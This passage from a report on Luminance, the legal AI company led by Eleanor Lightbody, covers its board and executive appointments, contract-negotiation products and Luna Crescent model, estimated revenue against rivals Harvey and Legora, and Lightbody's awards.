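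The new investors also gained board seats. Hyun Koo of March Capital joined the board on 11 March 2024, the same day as Lightbody. Companies House records show that Luminance Holding Limited stopped controlling Luminance on that date. The Series B therefore probably closed about three weeks before its announcement. Sriram Chandrasekar of Point72 joined the board on 30 January 2025.

In January 2025 Luminance announced Martina King, a director since 19 November, as its chair. King was chief executive of Featurespace, a Cambridge company that supplies AI to banks and other financial institutions, and Lightbody said she wanted King's experience of expanding technology businesses. Featurespace's chief legal officer had praised Luminance Corporate at its launch in 2021, and Luminance's chief technology officer, Simon Rogers, had come from Featurespace. An investor database, Village's *Invoke Capital*,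 also lists Featurespace among Invoke's investments, so King, like Lightbody four years earlier, came from a company that Invoke had apparently backed.

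## Expansion, competition and awards, March 2025 to December 2026

In *Luminance unveils major product update with institutional memory* (Saunders, 2026), Graham Sills, Luminance's co-founder and director of AI, said that the company's hiring after the Series C was mainly in the United States, for jobs dealing with customers before and after a sale, while the research team grew slowly. Luminance (2026) reported that its staff grew by more than 40% in 2025. From a base of 250, that gives about 350 people, well short of the 450 implied by Lightbody's February 2025 forecast.

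### New senior managers

Daniel Head joined Luminance as president to sharpen its sales strategy, build closer relationships with large customers and support growth abroad. He had held senior posts at Salesforce, been chief revenue officer of the marketing software company Braze and, most recently, run the AI company Jacquard. Lightbody said that Head understood "both the opportunity and the responsibility" in Luminance's work and would help it meet growing demand. Luminance's announcement is undated but mentions more than 1,000 customers, so it probably comes from late 2025 or early 2026. Sales had been Lightbody's speciality, and the operation had perhaps become too large for her to direct alongside her other work.

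On 16 March 2026 Luminance announced Greg Pelander as chief technology officer, a post Simon Rogers had held earlier. Pelander is based in Cambridge and is responsible for technology strategy, engineering and infrastructure. He had been a vice-president of engineering at the productivity software company ClickUp, after eight years at SurveyMonkey and six at Yahoo. Lightbody praised his record of building strong engineering teams and matching technical plans to business goals. All three of his former employers make products for a wide range of people and none specialises in law, which is useful experience for a company trying to sell beyond legal departments.

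Don Riddick became chief legal officer on 29 September 2026. According to LawFuel's *New Chief Legal Officer At Luminance* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement, Riddick leads the legal, governance and compliance functions and advises the board on legal risk. Lightbody said she valued his experience in businesses where AI, data and regulation meet, and that he "has also sat where our customers sit". Law360's headline, *Legal Software Co. Luminance Taps Former Client As CLO*, also describes him as a former client.

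The former client was Featurespace, where Riddick was chief legal officer for more than five years, until after Visa bought the company in December 2024. He had helped bring Luminance's software into Featurespace, so he must be the Featurespace lawyer who praised Luminance Corporate at its launch in 2021. He shared a Featurespace background with King and Rogers, but not with Head or Pelander.

### From legal teams to whole companies

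Lawyers are a small part of most companies, but salespeople, buyers and finance staff also need to know what the contracts say. Selling to them lets Luminance earn more from existing customers. Business Weekly's *Luminance expands AI power play with Compliance module launch* (2025) reports that on 8 July 2025 Luminance launched the first of a series of AI agents for other departments. The agent compares contracts with a company's internal policies and with outside sources such as regulations and sanctions lists.

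In November 2025 Luminance merged its three product lines, Corporate, Diligence and Discovery, into one platform. According to Contrary Research, the platform drafts, negotiates and analyses contracts, tracks the duties they create, searches documents for investigations, and handles requests between lawyers and other staff. A sales representative can fill in a form and get a standard contract without waiting for a lawyer. The legal department still sets the template and decides which terms the representative may change.

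Luminance next added a memory of past negotiations, which it announced on 27 January 2026. "Enterprise amnesia is real and it's costly," Lightbody said in the announcement. Suppose a company normally accepts confidentiality terms of no more than three years but once gave a supplier five in return for a lower price. The signed contract records the five years but not the reason. If the supplier asks for five again after the lawyer who agreed to it has left, nobody knows whether the exception still makes sense.

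Luminance's software now keeps the history of the negotiation and looks it up when needed to answer a question. Sills told Saunders that this had become possible because language models can reason better and take in much more text at once. The software can retrieve only what someone recorded, so if the two sides agreed the lower price over the phone, the reason is still lost.

Luminance said the update would cut negotiation time by 90%, compared with 70–80% before. A job that once took ten hours would take one hour, rather than the two or three it took with the old version. Sills said Luminance times its own negotiations and compares them with customers' reports of how long theirs take. Because this compares people who know the software well with customers' estimates, the saving for an ordinary user is probably smaller.

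A second claim, that legal teams would get 30% of their time back, is a projection based on how an average team divides its work and how often its members have to ask colleagues for background. Luminance's general counsel, Harry Borovick, also said the company had been cutting negotiation time by 70–80% "for a decade", although for about half of that period it sold software for reviewing contracts that had already been signed.

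Lightbody said the memory distinguished Luminance's platform from anything else on the market. Harvey had announced a similar feature 19 days earlier but had not released it, because Harvey was still working through privacy and governance problems with its law-firm customers. Luminance was already testing its version with Deloitte, Ingram Micro and others, and planned a general release on 25 February. Luminance's focus on in-house teams probably helped, because an in-house team works for one company and doesn't have to keep clients' secrets from each other as a law firm does.

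On 11 March, at the Legalweek conference in New York, Luminance opened its automated negotiation tool, formerly called Autopilot, to staff outside the legal department (Luminance, 2026). *Luminance opens AI contract tool with clearer reasoning* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions procurement, sales and operations. Customers choose who may use the tool and whether people take part in a negotiation. The tool also now shows the history behind each decision, which Lightbody said made "the why behind choices totally transparent".

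That record matters more when the user is not a lawyer. A sales representative close to a deal has less training than a lawyer to notice that the software has conceded too much, and a reason to overlook it. Confidentiality agreements are a sensible place to start, since Luminance estimates that they make up over 15% of companies' contracts and most are routine. Luminance was still testing the tool with selected customers in March, and planned a full launch that spring. It again gave no error rate and no results against another company's negotiating software.

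### Luna Crescent

Lightbody had argued since 2024 that law needs specialised models. On 19 June 2026 Luminance announced one called Luna Crescent, the first of a planned series. Luminance had tested it against general models. Its developers fine-tuned it, which normally means training an existing model further on a narrower subject, but Luminance has not named the original model. Fine-tuning is usually far cheaper than building a model from scratch, so the estimates of $20 million to $30 million for a specialised model may not apply to Luna Crescent.

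Luna's developers trained it on only a small part of the more than 220 million legal documents that Luminance says its platform has handled. In *The era of vertical AI is here*, Sills describes a selection of difficult examples covering about 3.4 million legal concepts and data points. The developers also trained Luna to take answers from the contract and to report when the information is missing, whereas a general chatbot asked for a contract's liability cap may invent one if the contract has none.

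To test Luna, Luminance's researchers built a benchmark called ContractIQ Bench from 189,000 data points that people had labelled and checked. Its questions concern clauses such as liability caps, confidentiality duties and rights to end a contract without giving a reason. The researchers used documents and legal concepts that were not in Luna's training data, so it could not succeed by memorising the answers. Legal experts also compared answers without knowing which model had produced them.

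Luminance reported these results:

- Luna was 5% more accurate than leading general-purpose models at understanding contracts.
- The experts preferred its answers "the majority of the time".
- It produced text nearly four times as fast, at 200 to 400 tokens a second (a token is a short word or part of one), so a job of 30 seconds would take less than eight.

Testing on unseen documents and hiding the models' identities are good practice. But Luminance wrote the test, and it did not publish the other models' names or any model's score. Without the scores, it is hard to tell how significant the 5% is. If it means five percentage points, a rise from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the mistakes, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half. Similarly, a majority of the experts' choices could mean 51% or 90%.

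According to Sills, Luminance uses general models wherever they do better, and Luna for tasks such as recognising unusually worded clauses and noticing missing ones. This partly explains what the company's own model is for, a question Lightbody had left open. Sills also expects general models to keep improving, so Luminance will have to repeat the test to know whether Luna is still ahead. Even if Luna lost its lead, it would still have the advantage of running in Luminance's own cloud environment, so that fewer outside companies handle customers' contracts.

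### The advisory board and Ingram Micro

On 9 July 2026 Luminance launched a customer advisory board, an invitation-only group that discusses how companies adopt and govern AI and gives Luminance's managers its views on the company's long-term direction (Luminance, 2026). The founding members include senior people from BBC Studios, Ingram Micro, Slaughter and May, Staples Canada and the minerals company Imerys. Lightbody said that AI had "become a leadership discussion" and that she wanted to bring together leaders facing the same questions.

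The board's best-known member is Lord Burnett of Maldon, who headed the judiciary in England and Wales as Lord Chief Justice. He stepped down in 2023, So (2026) reports in *Canadian Lawyer*. His presence lends the board prestige, but Luminance lists him by his former office, not as a representative of any customer. Slaughter and May is both a customer and a shareholder, so it has its own interest in Luminance's success.

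Taylor (2026), in *Two global tech businesses combine to transform contract intelligence*, reported on 25 November that Ingram Micro, which distributes technology products and manages supply chains, had deployed Luminance's software across its systems. Ingram Micro is a customer of Luminance, and the companies did not merge, despite the headline.

Ingram Micro was not a new customer, since it had been testing the memory feature in January. According to the announcement, which LawFuel published as a sponsored post on 19 November, *Ingram Micro unlocks Contract Intelligence across the enterprise* (2026), the company operates in 57 countries and used to keep its contracts in separate local stores. Teams in five business functions can now search them and see how the company negotiated them. Luminance claims a reduction of more than 90% in "sourcing contract information", presumably the time it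 takes. The five functions are better evidence than the percentage, because they show that at least one large customer uses the product well beyond its legal department.

### Revenue and rivals

Luminance passed 1,000 customers in 2025. IT Brief UK's *Eleanor Lightbody wins Tech Businesswoman of the Year award* (2025) gave that figure on 18 November, nine months after the company had reported just over 700. Luminance had previously added about 100 customers a year. Contrary Research repeated the figure of more than 1,000 in May 2026, as did Luminance in July. Either customer growth slowed sharply or the company kept using an outdated round number.

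Luminance said its revenue doubled in 2025 for the second year running, but Sills would not give Saunders the amount. Sacra estimates annual recurring revenue of about $30 million at the end of 2024 and $60 million a year later. Contrary Research also gives $30 million for 2024, from an estimate it calls unverified. The two 2024 figures are probably the same estimate, because both sources also give growth of 150% for that year. Sacra may have reached $60 million by doubling its 2024 figure to match Luminance's claim, in which case any error in the 2024 figure would carry over.

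Sacra's estimates fit the company's other claims. Its growth rates imply that revenue rose about 5.5 times between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and Luminance reported a sixfold rise for Corporate over roughly that period. If the estimates are right, the average customer paid about $43,000 a year at the end of 2024 and no more than $60,000 a year at the end of 2025.

North American revenue grew by 127% in 2025 and included Luminance's first eight-figure contract. If US revenue started at 40% of the company's total and grew at the same rate as the region's, its share rose to about 45%. Lightbody had said it would very soon be half.

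Harvey and Legora, both younger than Luminance, have raised far more money. Harvey, founded in 2022, raised $550 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to *Harvey hits $15.5bn valuation in largest fundraising round yet* (Lewallen, 2026). That round alone was more than three times the $165 million Luminance says it has raised in total. Legora, a Stockholm company founded in 2023, was valued at $5.6 billion in spring 2026. Both sell to in-house teams as well as law firms, so they compete with Luminance for its main customers.

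It would be wrong to set Harvey's $15.5 billion beside Luminance's $60 million and conclude that Harvey is some 250 times larger. Revenue is what customers pay in a year. A valuation is the price per share in the latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares, so it depends on what investors expect the company to earn in future. Luminance has not disclosed its own valuation, and its revenue is a poor guide to it:

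| Basis | Valuation as a multiple of yearly revenue | Implied value of Luminance at $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, an established legal publisher | about 5 | about $0.3 billion |
| Beauhurst's undated figure for Luminance, set against estimated 2024 revenue | about 13 | about $0.8 billion |
| Legora in spring 2026 | about 56 | about $3.4 billion |

Legora seems to be ahead of Luminance on revenue. Legora, then about three years old, had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue by April 2026, with more than 1,000 customers. Luminance, about eleven years old, would have reached about $75 million by then if its revenue had kept doubling every year.

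Contrary Research argues that the main danger for Luminance is selling too slowly, more than having a weaker model, because customers rarely replace legal software once it is part of their daily work. If so, the American sales hires and Head's appointment address the right problem, but Harvey and Legora can afford to hire many more people.

### Awards and public appearances

Lightbody's honours come from two awards programmes, one for legal innovation and one for British technology, and from two press lists. The first two honours in the table appear in The Org's *Eleanor Lightbody*, and the third appears on SXSW London's speaker page of the same title.

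| Honour | Awarding body | Year | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation Trailblazer Award | Law.com, at its Legal Innovation Awards | 2021 | her work in the technology sector |
| 35 Women Under 35 | Management Today | not stated | none beyond the age limit in the title |
| Ones To Watch | The Times | not stated | none |
| Tech Businesswoman of the Year | UK Tech Awards | 2025 | leading Luminance through global expansion and commercial growth |

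Lightbody received the Law.com award in her first year at Luminance, so it can hardly reflect long-term results there. Luminance's *See Our Press Releases* lists two awards for the company from the same programme, and hers may be one of them. It also lists a colleague, Jaeger Glucina, as having made the Management Today list.

The "Ones To Watch" list is probably from The Times, which SXSW London's page credits. Another version of Lightbody's biography credits the Financial Times, but the SXSW London page is the more reliable source. Only the original list would confirm the publisher and the year.

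The UK Tech Awards prize is the most substantial of the four because it is based on her record as chief executive. IT Brief UK's report on it cites the move towards in-house teams, the $115 million raised in two rounds, and the fact that women held more than half of the executive and board positions at Luminance. Legal IT Professionals reported that King, Luminance's chair, had won the same prize the year before, in 2024. King was running Featurespace at the time.

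Lightbody's best-documented conference appearance of this period is at SXSW London, a technology and culture festival with a broader audience than the security conference where she spoke in 2017. The festival's speaker page mentions the Series C, so the page dates from 2025 or later. Luminance quoted her in its March 2026 Legalweek announcement but did not say that she spoke there.

Lightbody was still chief executive on 29 September 2026, when she welcomed Riddick to the company, and there is no sign of a change since.
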